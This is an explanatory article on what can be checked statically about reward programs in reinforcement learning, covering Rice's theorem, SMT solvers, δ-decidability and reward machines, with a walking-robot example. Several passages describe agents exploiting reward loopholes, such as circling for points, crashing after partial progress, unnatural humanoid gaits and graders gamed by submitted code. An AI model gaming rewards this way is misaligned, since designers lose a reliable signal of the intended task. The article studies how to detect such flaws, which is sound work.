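# Reward functions written as general-purpose programs: what can and cannot be checked

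## What is a reward program, and what would one want to know about it before training?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The learner, or *agent*, acts in some environment. It might drive a car in traffic, control a robot in a simulator, or be a language model working on a coding task. After each action it receives a number, the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. The agent is told nothing else about the task. If the rule that computes the reward is wrong, the agent learns the wrong task, and a stronger training algorithm only makes it better at that task.

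The rule that assigns reward is usually software. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that no artificial agent perceives reward by nature, so someone has to program it, even for a robot that works in the physical world. A *reward program* is code that takes what an agent did, or the state that resulted, and returns the number that training maximises. For a language model, the reward program is often a *grader*, such as a test suite or an answer checker, whose result on the model's output serves as the reward. Most people write reward programs in a *general-purpose language* such as Python, which is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation. The alternative is a *restricted language*, which leaves out features such as unbounded loops so that its programs are easier to analyse.

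### Policy, trajectory and return

At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′. The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function R takes (s, a, s′) and returns a number.

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write this as

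G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ)

for a trajectory τ with n states. Because chance plays a part in most environments, one policy can produce many trajectories, and a policy's score is the average of G over all of them, weighted by how likely each is. An *optimal* policy is one that no other policy beats on that score. So a designer writes a rule about single steps, while the training algorithm selects for the average over whole runs. Many faults in rewards come from the distance between the two.

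A robot that should walk at a commanded speed makes a compact example:

r = max(0, exp(−e²/0.25) − 0.0002·T)

Here e is the velocity error, the gap between the commanded and actual speed, and ranges from 0 to 2 metres per second. T is the sum of the squared torques at the robot's joints, a measure of effort, and ranges from 0 to 10,000. The exponential term equals 1 when the robot moves at exactly the commanded speed, about 0.37 when it is off by half a metre per second, and almost 0 when it is off by 2. The second term subtracts a penalty for effort. The outer max replaces any negative total with zero. Rewards of this general form are common. *A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that use language models to write and revise reward code, notes that most Python reward functions are weighted sums and that later revisions mainly tune the weights.

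### A black box or a text

Standard training algorithms treat the reward as a black box. They submit a situation and get a number back, without access to the code that produced it. Toro Icarte and colleagues regard this as a waste, since the code already exists. They propose writing rewards as small machines with a few internal states. For a task such as "deliver coffee to the office", the machine has one state for before the robot picks up the coffee and another for after, and an agent with access to that structure can learn each stage separately. They wanted agents to learn faster, but access to the code also helps a person check the reward before training, because the code determines the reward for every situation and a query returns it for only one.

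The only way to check a black box is to test it, which means running it on chosen inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing graders before training starts by *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program many generated or altered inputs and looks for wrong verdicts. *Static analysis* establishes facts about a program from its text, without running it. Møller and Schwartzbach write in *Static Program Analysis* that testing may reveal errors but cannot show that there are none, while a static analysis can cover all possible executions if it approximates in the right way. For example, an argument from the formula covers every pair of e and T, including those that a million tests would leave unexamined.

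Approximation is necessary because many questions about general-purpose programs are *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure always answers them correctly in finite time. The standard example is whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Bertrand Meyer, a professor of software engineering, cautions in Communications of the ACM that undecidability rules out only a tool that is right about every program, and that tools can still answer the question for very large classes of actual programs.

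An analysis is *sound* if it never declares a property true when it is false, though it may raise false alarms. It is *complete* if it proves the property whenever the property holds, so it raises no false alarms. Meyer adds that these terms have meaning only once someone has decided what counts as a violation. For example, a tool might wrongly report that a program runs forever. If the program is supposed to finish, the report is a false alarm and the tool is incomplete. If the program controls a factory and is supposed never to stop, the tool has approved a program that will stop, so it is unsound. For a reward program, running forever is the violation, because training cannot continue until the program returns a reward.

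Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that rejects every program is sound. Meyer holds that soundness matters more than completeness in practice, but also that programmers soon abandon a tool whose useful warnings are lost among false ones. Reward programs add a reason to care about soundness. In ordinary software, a missed fault may lie on an input that never comes up, but an agent in training searches for the inputs that give the highest reward, so it tends to find a missed fault that increases its reward.

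Many analysis tools rely on an *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings or sets can be satisfied, and gives an example if it can. To check that a reward never exceeds 1, one asks the solver whether any permitted input gives a reward above 1. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the bound holds. If it finds one, the designer can inspect that input as a counterexample. The result can depend on how the formula represents numbers. The survey article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* describes a search routine that computes the midpoint of two positions by adding them and halving the sum. This is correct for mathematical integers, but with the 32-bit integers of many programming languages, two positions of 2³⁰ add up to a number too large to store, and the sum wraps round to a negative one. A solver can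 find this failure only if it works with fixed-width integers. Likewise, a proof about a reward's formula applies to its code only if the proof models the computer's arithmetic.

### Four levels of question

What a designer would like to know before training falls into four levels, which differ in how much one needs besides the code.

**Execution.** Does the program always terminate? Does it read only the robot's speed and torques, or also files, clocks and the simulator's internals? Can it return NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as zero divided by zero? Questions like these arise for any program. Good answers are necessary but are little guide to how well a policy trained on the reward will perform. *A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports one round of Eureka on the task of making a simulated robot arm press a button. Eureka uses a language model to write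 candidate rewards. All eight candidates passed verification. After a million training steps under each, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

Before training, one would want to know whether the reward is bounded, since an enormous reward in one state could outweigh everything else. One would also want to know whether the reward falls when torque rises, as the designer of the walking robot presumably intended. Both questions are about the function that maps the inputs to a single number, so one can ask them without knowing anything about walking, as long as the ranges of the inputs are known.

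A reward can look sensible at every step and still produce a bad total, or return. Suppose a driving reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 20 for a collision. A car that covers 100 metres of a 200-metre trip and then crashes collects 80 points, while a car that stays parked collects none. Each term has the expected sign, yet the crash scores higher. Knox and colleagues propose this comparison as a check, arguing that any appropriate set of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. More generally, whenever people agree that trajectory τ₁ is worse than τ₂, the return G(τ₁) should be less than G(τ₂), and a single pair that breaks this rule proves the reward is flawed. They also describe a loophole that lets an agent collect reward by going in circles. If a reward counts every metre gained towards the goal and deducts nothing for metres lost, each lap earns the same points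 again and the agent never has to arrive.

Comparing two given trajectories requires no training, only running the reward code on each and adding up the rewards. Some automated systems already do this. CARD, another method in the *BIRD's-Eye View* comparison, keeps trajectories from earlier rounds and tests whether a candidate reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. The question about circles is wider because it covers every loop the environment allows, including those nobody has recorded.

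**Behaviour.** What will an optimal agent actually do? This is what the designer cares about in the end, and the reward code cannot answer it alone. The reason is visible in the Bellman equation, the standard condition that optimal behaviour satisfies, which Toro Icarte and colleagues give in this form:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) )

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The sum is over the possible next states s′, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The reward code supplies r, and the environment supplies p, the probability of each next state. A change in p can change the best action even if r stays the same.

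The walking robot shows how easily this happens. Suppose the commanded speed is 0.5 metres per second and standing still takes a torque sum of 200. The reward for standing is then 0.37 − 0.04, or about 0.33 per step. On a firm floor, where walking at the right speed takes a torque sum of 1,000, the reward for walking is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the robot does better to walk. On soft sand, where the same gait takes 4,000, the same reward program gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for walking, so the robot does better to stand.

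Observed behaviour can surprise even the people who release a reward with a benchmark. *BIRD's-Eye View* examined policies trained on HumanoidBench, a suite of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% on the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. The panel was small, and both raters were co-authors. The paper also has less subjective evidence, since hand-scripted policies that hopped while facing backwards, or rocked in place, earned comparable reward. The difficulty is finding such trajectories in the first place, because the return is simple to calculate once someone has thought of one.

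Knox and colleagues argue that a reward should be judged independently of the algorithm that will optimise it. But designers commonly train an agent, watch it, adjust the reward and repeat. The adjustments may suit that algorithm and length of training but have unknown effects with others. Questions about execution, reward and return fit the independent approach well because none of them involves a learning algorithm.

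### The same reward in Python

The formula for the walking robot fits on one line. Reward code in a working project tends to grow, with a plausible reason for each addition. The version below keeps the formula and adds a counter for steps at the wrong speed, a loop that penalizes slipping feet, and a simulator call that checks whether the robot is about to fall.

```python
import math

off_pace = 0                          # keeps its value between calls

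def reward(robot, sim, target):
    global off_pace
    e = abs(target - robot.speed())
    T = sum(torque ** 2 for torque in robot.torques())

    if e > 0.5:
        off_pace += 1

    slip = 0.0
    contact = sim.first_contact()
    while contact is not None:        # one pass per point of contact
        slip += contact.sliding / contact.force
        contact = contact.next

    if sim.look_ahead(robot, seconds=0.2).fallen:
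        return 0.0

    return max(0.0, math.exp(-e**2 / 0.25) - 0.0002 * T
                    - 0.01 * slip - 0.001 * off_pace)
```

The formula has no loop, so termination is hardly a concern. The Python loop ends only if the simulator's chain of contacts ends, and nothing in the function guarantees that. A contact with zero force causes a division by zero. Depending on the simulator's number type, Python either halts with an error or continues with a value such as NaN. In the NaN case, the last line hides the fault because Python evaluates `max(0.0, nan)` as 0.0, so the training log shows an ordinary zero.

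The inputs are also harder to list. The formula depends only on e and T. The function depends on those, the contacts, the counter and everything that `look_ahead` reads. If `look_ahead` runs on the live simulation rather than a copy, calling the reward changes the simulation it is measuring. Torque appears once in the formula, with a minus sign. In the function, it also affects the result through the simulator, because it can determine whether the robot is about to fall. Whether `slip` can be negative, and so raise the reward, depends on a sign convention in someone else's code.

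The counter makes the reward depend on history, so the same movement from the same state gets a lower reward late in a run than early on. Toro Icarte and colleagues call such rewards non-Markovian. An agent that sees only the current state cannot tell why the reward has changed. The function never resets the counter to zero. If no other code resets it between runs, then after 1,000 steps at the wrong speed the counter alone subtracts 1.0, the most the exponential term can contribute. Every later reward in training is then zero unless `slip` turns negative.

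## What does Rice's theorem rule out for reward code?

The Python reward for the walking robot left several questions open, including whether its loop always ends and whether the slip term can ever raise the reward. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory from the early 1950s, shows that no single tool can answer such questions correctly for every reward program.

A program computes a function from inputs to outputs, and that function is undefined on any input that makes the program run forever. A property of such functions is *non-trivial* if at least one program computes a function that has it and at least one computes a function that lacks it. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial property of the function a program computes is undecidable.

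Two programs compute the same function if they return the same outputs on the same inputs, however different their texts are. So the theorem covers "returns 0 on every input" but not "contains a while loop", which a tool can check by reading the text. Nor does it cover "halts within 1,000 steps on this input", because a slower program for the same function might need 1,001 steps. A tool can check this property by running the program for 1,000 steps. A tool can also check whether the text contains a call that opens a file, but whether the program ever reaches that call is undecidable, by the argument that follows.

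### The proof, and a reward that always terminates

The proof relies on the *halting problem*, the undecidable question of whether an arbitrary program M ever stops. For example, a tool that could decide whether any reward program returns 0 on every input, and so never gives a reward, could also decide whether M stops. For any M, we can write a new program that runs M, discards the result and then returns 0. The new program returns 0 on every input if M stops and never returns if M runs forever, so deciding whether it always returns 0 would also decide whether M stops.

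The same construction works for other properties, with any program whose function has the property in place of "return 0". If the function that is undefined everywhere also has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead.

A designer could object that a reward program that may hang is already faulty, so the proof uses only programs that nobody would accept. Suppose, then, that every reward program always terminates. The following one does:

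```python
def reward(t):
    m = Machine(M)            # M, ready to start
    for _ in range(t):
        m.step()              # has no effect once M has halted
    return 1 if m.halted else 0
```

The loop makes t passes, so the program returns a number for every t. If M halts at step k, the reward is 0 for every t below k and 1 from k onwards. If M never halts, the reward is 0 for every t. Determining whether the reward is ever 1 is therefore equivalent to determining whether M halts, which no tool can do for every M.

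M can be a very short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists, so the function gives a reward for some t exactly if the conjecture is false. A grader that runs a language model's submitted program under a time limit, and gives a reward if the program finishes, has the same structure, with the submission in place of M.

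Rice's original theorem, in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953), concerns the set of values that a program produces, which for a reward program is the set of rewards it can return. Rice proved that no procedure decides any non-trivial property of that set, even for programs that always terminate. He extended this result to the *primitive recursive* functions, which need only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start, like the loop in the example.

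*Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) describes Rice's theorem as false for primitive recursive functions. This does not contradict Rice's version, which covers only properties determined by the set of rewards a program can return. The reward at t = 5 is a property of the program's function, but that set does not determine it. If the program always terminates, anyone can find that reward by running it. The paper finds that many other questions remain undecidable for these functions, including whether a function returns the same value on every input, in which case it would teach the agent nothing as a reward.

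*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) recalls a classical result that, for programs that always terminate, a general procedure that has the code can decide exactly the same properties as one that treats the program as a black box and can only submit inputs and see outputs. Reading a reward function's code still helps someone reason about that particular function, but access to code gives no advantage to a procedure that has to be right about every program that always terminates.

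### Four properties a designer might want

The step-counting reward can be built into other rewards. Let h(t) be its value, where t is a number in the state with no upper limit, such as the length of a transcript. Each reward in the table has the wanted property exactly when M never halts, because h(t) is then always 0.

| Wanted property | Reward built from M | What happens if M halts at step k |
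|---|---|---|
| The reward is bounded | t · h(t) | From t = k the reward equals t and grows without limit |
| It never pays in a forbidden state | h(t) in forbidden states, 0 elsewhere | It pays in forbidden states from t = k |
| It equals another reward r | r + h(t) | It differs from r by 1 from t = k |
| It is independent of the torque sum T | exp(−e²/0.25) − 0.0002 · T · h(t) | It depends on T from t = k |

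A tool that decided any one of these properties for all reward programs would solve the halting problem. These properties are ordinary requirements. The designer of a reward function for driving would want to know that it never rewards a collision, and someone tidying up old reward code would want to know that the new version computes the same rewards as the old one.

Even though the question is undecidable, a tool that tries every input in turn will eventually find one that earns reward in a forbidden state, if such an input exists. If none exists, the search never ends and never shows that the remaining inputs are safe. Boundedness is even harder to check, because no single input can show that a reward has no upper bound. An input with a reward above 1 rules out 1 as a bound, but a larger bound might still hold.

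### Average returns

Training maximises the average return over whole runs. The simulator, the policy and the reward code together form a *probabilistic program*, an ordinary program that can also make random choices, and its output is the return. *On the hardness of analyzing probabilistic programs* (Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja, 2018) establishes how hard it is to determine the expected output of such programs when the output is never negative.

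They state their results in terms of the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which ranks questions by how many alternations of "there is" and "for every" are needed to reduce them to checks that a computer can finish. "M halts" means that there is a number k such that M has stopped after k steps. This question has a single "there is", so it belongs to the class Σ₁, and a search can confirm a yes. "M never halts" means that for every k, M is still running after k steps. This question belongs to Π₁, where a search can confirm only a no. "M halts on every input" means that for every input there is a suitable k, so it belongs to Π₂, where search alone can in general confirm neither answer. Its opposite, "M runs forever on some input", is in Σ₂. A question is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other question in it.

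For an expected return E and a given number q, the results are:

| Question | Class | In terms of finite checks |
|---|---|---|
| Is E greater than q? | Σ₁-complete | There is a number of steps within which finished runs already contribute more than q |
| Is E less than q? | Σ₂-complete | There is a margin such that, for every number of steps, the contribution stays below q by at least that margin |
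| Is E finite? | Σ₂-complete | There is some q for which the previous answer is yes |
| Is E exactly q? | Π₂-complete | E is neither greater nor less than q |

Lower bounds are the easiest to confirm because the contributions only add up. A tool can follow all sequences of coin tosses for longer and longer, and once the total passes q, it stays above q. The question is still undecidable. Consider a program that tosses a fair coin, returns 1 on heads, and on tails runs M before returning 1. Its expected output is 1 if M halts and ½ if it does not, so a tool that could always tell whether the expected output exceeds ½ would solve the halting problem.

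Confirming an upper bound on the average output E requires knowing how much the unfinished runs could still add. The proof uses a program that draws two numbers i and k at random, each taking the value n with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. It then runs M on the i-th possible input and returns 2ᵏ⁺¹ if M halts after exactly k steps, and 0 otherwise. The large return value cancels the small chance of drawing the right k, so the i-th input adds 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ to the average if M halts on it, however long M takes. These fractions add up to 1 over all inputs, so E is less than 1 exactly if M runs forever on at least one input. Even with a device that answered every halting question, a search could confirm true upper bounds but not decide them in general, and it could not always confirm exact values. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) summarises an earlier version of these results: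 one can compute arbitrarily close approximations from below but in general not from above.

To show that exploiting a loophole earns less than the intended behaviour, a designer needs a lower bound on the return of the intended policy and an upper bound on the return of the exploit. Following more runs for longer provides only lower bounds, or only upper bounds if all the rewards are penalties.

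Most of the difficulty disappears if every run ends and the return lies in a known range. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the runs explored so far have a total probability of 99% and contribute 0.60 to the expected return E. The remaining runs can add at most 0.01, so E is between 0.60 and 0.61, and exploring more runs narrows this interval. A limit on run length and a cap on each reward together guarantee both conditions.

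Exact values remain undecidable even then. If a reward function draws t at random, with probability 1/2ᵗ for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and returns h(t), the expected reward is zero exactly when M never halts. If M halts at step 1,000, the expected reward is 1/2⁹⁹⁹, which no experiment could distinguish from zero and a designer might reasonably ignore. But an agent that can choose t, for example by writing a longer transcript, can collect the full reward of 1 every time. Under training, whether the reward is ever non-zero therefore matters more than its average under random behaviour.

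Random sampling also complicates termination. Kaminski and colleagues describe a counter that starts at 10, moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, and stops at 0. It stops with probability 1, but the average number of steps is infinite, so a reward program containing such a loop would have an infinite average running time. Deciding whether a program stops with probability 1 is Π₂-complete, and deciding whether its average running time is finite is Σ₂-complete.

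### One program instead of all programs

Rice's theorem concerns procedures that work for every program. Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For example, a short proof shows that the walking robot's reward lies between 0 and 1 for every velocity error and torque sum. The exponential term is at most 1, the torque penalty is never negative, and the outer max replaces negative totals with zero. Apart from rounding, the same proof applies to the formula in Python.

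People often overlook that Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving properties of particular programs. The opening post of a forum thread titled *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* argued that one agent could never learn how another makes decisions by reading its source code. A reply pointed out that a program consisting only of "return 0" provably halts.

The theorem does have an indirect consequence for single programs. For any formal system that proves nothing false and whose proofs a computer can check, there is at least one specific reward program that never gives a reward, although the system cannot prove this. Otherwise, for every M that never halts, the system could prove that the step-counting reward program never gives a reward. A tool could then solve the halting problem by running M and searching for such a proof at the same time, since one of the two would eventually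 succeed. Nothing suggests that reward code for robots or games typically has this problem. The Python reward was hard to analyse for more ordinary reasons, such as a sign convention in someone else's code.

Rice's theorem does not apply to programs with a fixed limit on memory or running time. A program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so it either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever, and a tool can determine which. A program that always stops within 1,000 steps can read only a limited part of its input, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

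There can still be too many cases to check. A reward that depends on two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and checking a billion per second would take about 585 years. Each further 32-bit input multiplies that time by about four billion. The short proof about the walking robot uses the structure of the formula instead of enumerating inputs. When a finite program has too many inputs to enumerate, checking it in practice depends on finding such structure, which decidability alone does not guarantee.

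### Arguments that carry the theorem over to AI alignment

Several papers apply these results to AI systems as a whole. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that limits inherent to computing make total containment of a superintelligent machine impossible in principle. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that this does not preclude practical work on the foundations of safety. Fox (2024) disputes the use of Rice's theorem. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox builds a separate formalism for traits such as being contained or moral, and finds that the theorem does not in general carry over to them.

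*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) defines a *judge function* as a program that takes a model's input and output and returns true or false. This is a reward program with two possible values. The paper shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model satisfies the judge on every input. Its informal argument is that if such an algorithm existed, a model could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted. The paper presents its formal proof as essentially a restatement of Rice's theorem. It does not conclude that aligned systems are impossible, and it recommends building systems from components and operations already proved safe and designing them so that they always halt.

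Melo and colleagues go too far when they write that guaranteed halting also makes other non-trivial properties, including alignment, decidable. The step-counting reward is a counterexample, since it always halts but whether it ever gives a reward is still undecidable. The claim does hold for their worked case, a neural network with L-bit inputs, because one can check all 2ᴸ inputs. That check requires a limit on input length as well as guaranteed halting. They also suggest 2⁸⁰ as a tractable amount of work, but at a billion checks per second, a single machine would take about 38 million years.

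Another proposal by Melo and colleagues is more useful for reward code. They wrap a model in a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a harmless one, so the model itself need not be verified. A designer can wrap a reward in the same way, provided that the code inside terminates. Limiting the result to the range from 0 to 1 makes the reward bounded, whatever the inner code computes. If an outer test returns 0 in every forbidden state, the reward is always 0 there. If the inner code cannot access an input by any route, the reward does not depend on that input. Only equality with another reward cannot be guaranteed by a wrapper, short of replacing one program with the other. These guarantees hold by construction and need no analysis of the inner code, although limiting the range can also hide a fault that produced an absurdly large number. The filter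 also makes a system aligned only by the judge's standard. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge is correct, but a reward designer cannot assume this, because the judge is the program being checked.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no verifier of AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable, where tractable means running in time at most polynomial in the size of the system. Any two of the three are possible together. Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, but Agarwal applies it only to architectures that can carry out arbitrary computation, and notes that deployed language models are not strictly of that kind because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. For ordinary feedforward networks, the relevant result is that verification is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method is both always correct and always fast,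 though a method may still be fast on many networks of practical interest.

Agarwal also argues, less convincingly, that a tractable verifier can examine only finitely many inputs and so cannot certify a property over infinitely many. The example is a system that outputs 1 when its input x exceeds a threshold θ, and that counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only when 0.04 < x ≤ 0.06, so a verifier that tests no inputs in that range cannot tell them apart. But the verifier in Agarwal's definition receives the system itself, so it can read θ. The argument therefore limits black-box testing but not static analysis.

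Agarwal's experiment confirms that reading the system makes a difference. It uses a sound method that computes bounds on a small network's output from its weights, which covers every point in a region without testing each one. The method certified areas covering up to 49% of the region where the output should have stayed above a threshold, but was inconclusive for areas covering 64% or more. Agarwal treats the inconclusive results as the predicted loss of completeness, but they may not be. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may have been too low somewhere in the larger areas. If so, the method was correct not to certify them.

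The common reply to all these arguments is that designers choose which reward programs to write, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. They can write a program that is easy to prove correct and discard any version they cannot prove correct. This reply is convincing for rewards that people write by hand. It also works reasonably well when a language model writes the candidates, as in Eureka, since a tool can reject any candidate it cannot prove correct and have the model generate another.

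The reply is less convincing for code that the designer does not choose. A designer can pick a reward formula that is easy to prove things about, but cannot pick a policy this way because it emerges from training. A similar problem arises when a grader runs submitted programs, because the agent learning to earn the reward writes them. The designer can make every verdict computable by imposing a time limit, but must then decide what reward to give a correct program that needs slightly longer.

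## Which restrictions make questions about a reward decidable?

Writing rewards in a language that cannot express every computation is a natural response to Rice's theorem, but it does not by itself make questions about them decidable, because a language limited to bounded loops can still express the step-counting reward.

Even a language with no loops can be too expressive. Suppose it has whole numbers of any size, addition, subtraction and multiplication, and nothing else. A designer could still write the reward

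R(x, y, z) = −(x³ + y³ + z³ − 42)²

which is never positive, and equals 0 exactly when the three cubes add up to 42. Mathematicians looked for such numbers for decades before Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found them in 2019, and each has 17 digits. In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a general procedure to tell whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, the tenth problem on his famous list. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no such procedure exists. Since any polynomial equation can take the place of the one about cubes, no tool can decide for all rewards of this kind whether they ever reach 0.

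Decidability therefore depends less on whether the language is Turing-complete than on which values the inputs can take and which operations can combine them.

### Finite tables and linear arithmetic

The simplest restricted reward is a table with one number for every combination of state and action. Finding the largest value, or checking that no forbidden state gives a reward, takes one pass through the table. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the table has 10,000 entries. A robot with a camera has far too many possible states for such a table.

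Code without loops, on inputs of a fixed size, is a compact way of writing a very large table of rewards. Every question about single rewards is still decidable, but answering it can take a lot of computation. Suppose the inputs are n true-or-false values and the reward is 1 when some logical formula over them is true and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether the reward is ever 1 is then the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. SMT solvers still handle many large cases because they can rule out whole groups of inputs at once.

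Linear arithmetic also allows numbers of unlimited size. A program can add inputs, multiply them by constants, compare them and branch on the result, but it cannot multiply one input by another. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that every statement about whole numbers that uses only these operations is decidable, and the same is true for real numbers. A single system of linear inequalities over the reals takes polynomial time to solve, but each branch in the code can double the number of systems to consider. Whole-number statements that alternate "for every" with "there is" can take doubly exponential time to decide, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

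Linear arithmetic is more useful for rewards than it may look, because a weighted sum with fixed weights is linear in its terms, even if a term depends on the sensor readings in a complicated way.

### Does the reward always fall when torque rises?

The designer of the walking robot would probably expect it to, since torque appears with a minus sign in

r = max(0, exp(−e²/0.25) − 0.0002·T)

The question is about T, so a variable x between 0 and 1 can replace the exponential term. The reward is then max(0, x − 0.0002·T), which linear arithmetic can express. A solver can search for a counterexample, which would be a value of x and two torque sums T₁ < T₂ for which the reward at T₂ is at least as high as at T₁.

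The max has two branches and the comparison uses it twice, so there are four cases. If the total inside the max is positive for both torque sums, the reward is lower at T₂, as intended. If it is positive only at T₁, the reward falls to zero at T₂. It cannot be positive only at T₂, because more torque never raises it. The solver finds its counterexample in the fourth case, where neither total is positive. At e = 1 the exponential term is about 0.018, so the totals for T = 1,000 and T = 10,000 are about −0.18 and −1.98. The outer max turns both into 0, so the answer is no, because a tenfold increase in torque does not change the reward here. The same four cases do prove a weaker property, that the reward never *rises* with torque.

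Counterexamples like this one are common, because the reward is 0 over about 89% of the area covered by the permitted ranges of e and T. It is 0 wherever T is at least 5,000·exp(−4e²). This threshold is 5,000 when the robot moves at exactly the right speed, about 1,840 when it is off by half a metre per second, and 92 when it is off by a full metre per second. A robot commanded to walk at 1 metre per second therefore earns 0 if it stands still with a torque sum of 200. At the same torque, it would have to exceed about 0.1 metres per second to earn anything. Removing the outer max would make the reward fall everywhere as torque rises, but it would also allow negative rewards, and a robot that collects a penalty at every step may learn to end the run early by falling over.

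### Polynomials, exponentials and sines

Some reward terms multiply inputs, such as mechanical power, which is torque times speed. Alfred Tarski proved that every statement about polynomials over the real numbers is decidable, including statements with "for every" and "there is". The equation about cubes, which is hard to solve in whole numbers, is easy to solve in real numbers because x can be the cube root of 42, with y and z both zero.

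Tarski's method, known as *quantifier elimination*, removes variables from a statement until only a condition on the constants is left. For example, "e² + b·e + c is at least 0 for every e" becomes "b² is at most 4c". Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, note that elimination takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, even for linear formulas, and that many practical problems cannot be expressed with polynomials alone. They give the example of Flyspeck, a project to verify a proof about the densest way to stack spheres, which had to check thousands of inequalities containing functions such as arctangents and square roots.

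Adding the sine function makes the theory undecidable. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, a formula can use it to restrict real variables to whole numbers, and then Hilbert's tenth problem applies again. Richardson's theorem, from 1968, shows that for expressions with sines, exponentials and absolute values, no procedure can always tell whether an expression equals zero everywhere, so no procedure can always tell whether two such formulas define the same reward. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that Tarski's theory remains decidable when only the exponential function is added, provided that Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

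Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing a small error. Every variable must have a bounded range, and the user chooses a tolerance δ. For the statement "some x in the range has f(x) > 0", the *δ-strengthening* is "some x in the range has f(x) > δ". Their procedure always stops and reports either that the statement is true or that its δ-strengthening is false. If the maximum of f lies between 0 and δ, both reports are correct and the procedure may give either.

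The proof converts a statement into one number α, using a maximum for each "there is" and a minimum for each "for every". In the example, α is the maximum of f, and the statement is true if α is above 0. The exact question can be undecidable because no finite number of computed digits can show that a number is exactly 0. But a close enough approximation always shows that α is above 0 or that it is below δ.

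The procedure covers sine, exponentials, min and max, so it can handle clipped rewards. With these functions, deciding whether some input in a bounded range meets a condition is NP-complete, like the satisfiability problem. If the condition involves well-behaved differential equations, such as those in a physics simulation, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, and most computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than any in NP.

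Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, apply the same idea to SMT solvers. Their solver reports either that a formula is unsatisfiable or that it is satisfiable once its conditions are relaxed by δ. If the formula describes a violation, "unsatisfiable" proves that no violation exists, but the other result may be a false alarm, so the analysis is sound but not complete. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal, a solver built on this theory that also outputs proofs a separate program can check. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, extend the approach to statements that combine "there is" with "for every", such as "There is an input whose reward is at least that of every other input". The extension can therefore locate the input with the highest reward,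 which is also what an agent in training looks for.

The wording of the question affects how useful the answer is. Suppose the designer removes the outer max and asks again whether more torque can earn at least as much reward. More torque now always earns less, but two almost equal torque sums earn almost equal rewards, so the relaxed formula is satisfiable and the solver may raise a false alarm. If the designer requires the torque sums to differ by at least 1,000, the rewards differ by at least 0.2, so with δ = 0.01 the solver must report "unsatisfiable".

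### Reward machines

A reward that depends on history has infinitely many possible inputs, because a run can have any length. It can still be easy to check if it stores only a little information about that history. For example, the reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues, with their separate stages for fetching and delivering coffee, are *finite automata*, devices with finitely many internal states that move from one state to another as they read their input.

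*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) formally defines a reward machine. The designer first chooses a finite set of *propositions*, such as "at the goal" and "in the fire", and a *labelling function* that determines which of them are true at each step. The machine has a finite set of states U, a start state u₀, and two functions. One gives the next state from the current state and the true propositions, and the other gives a reward for each move between states. The objective is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ.

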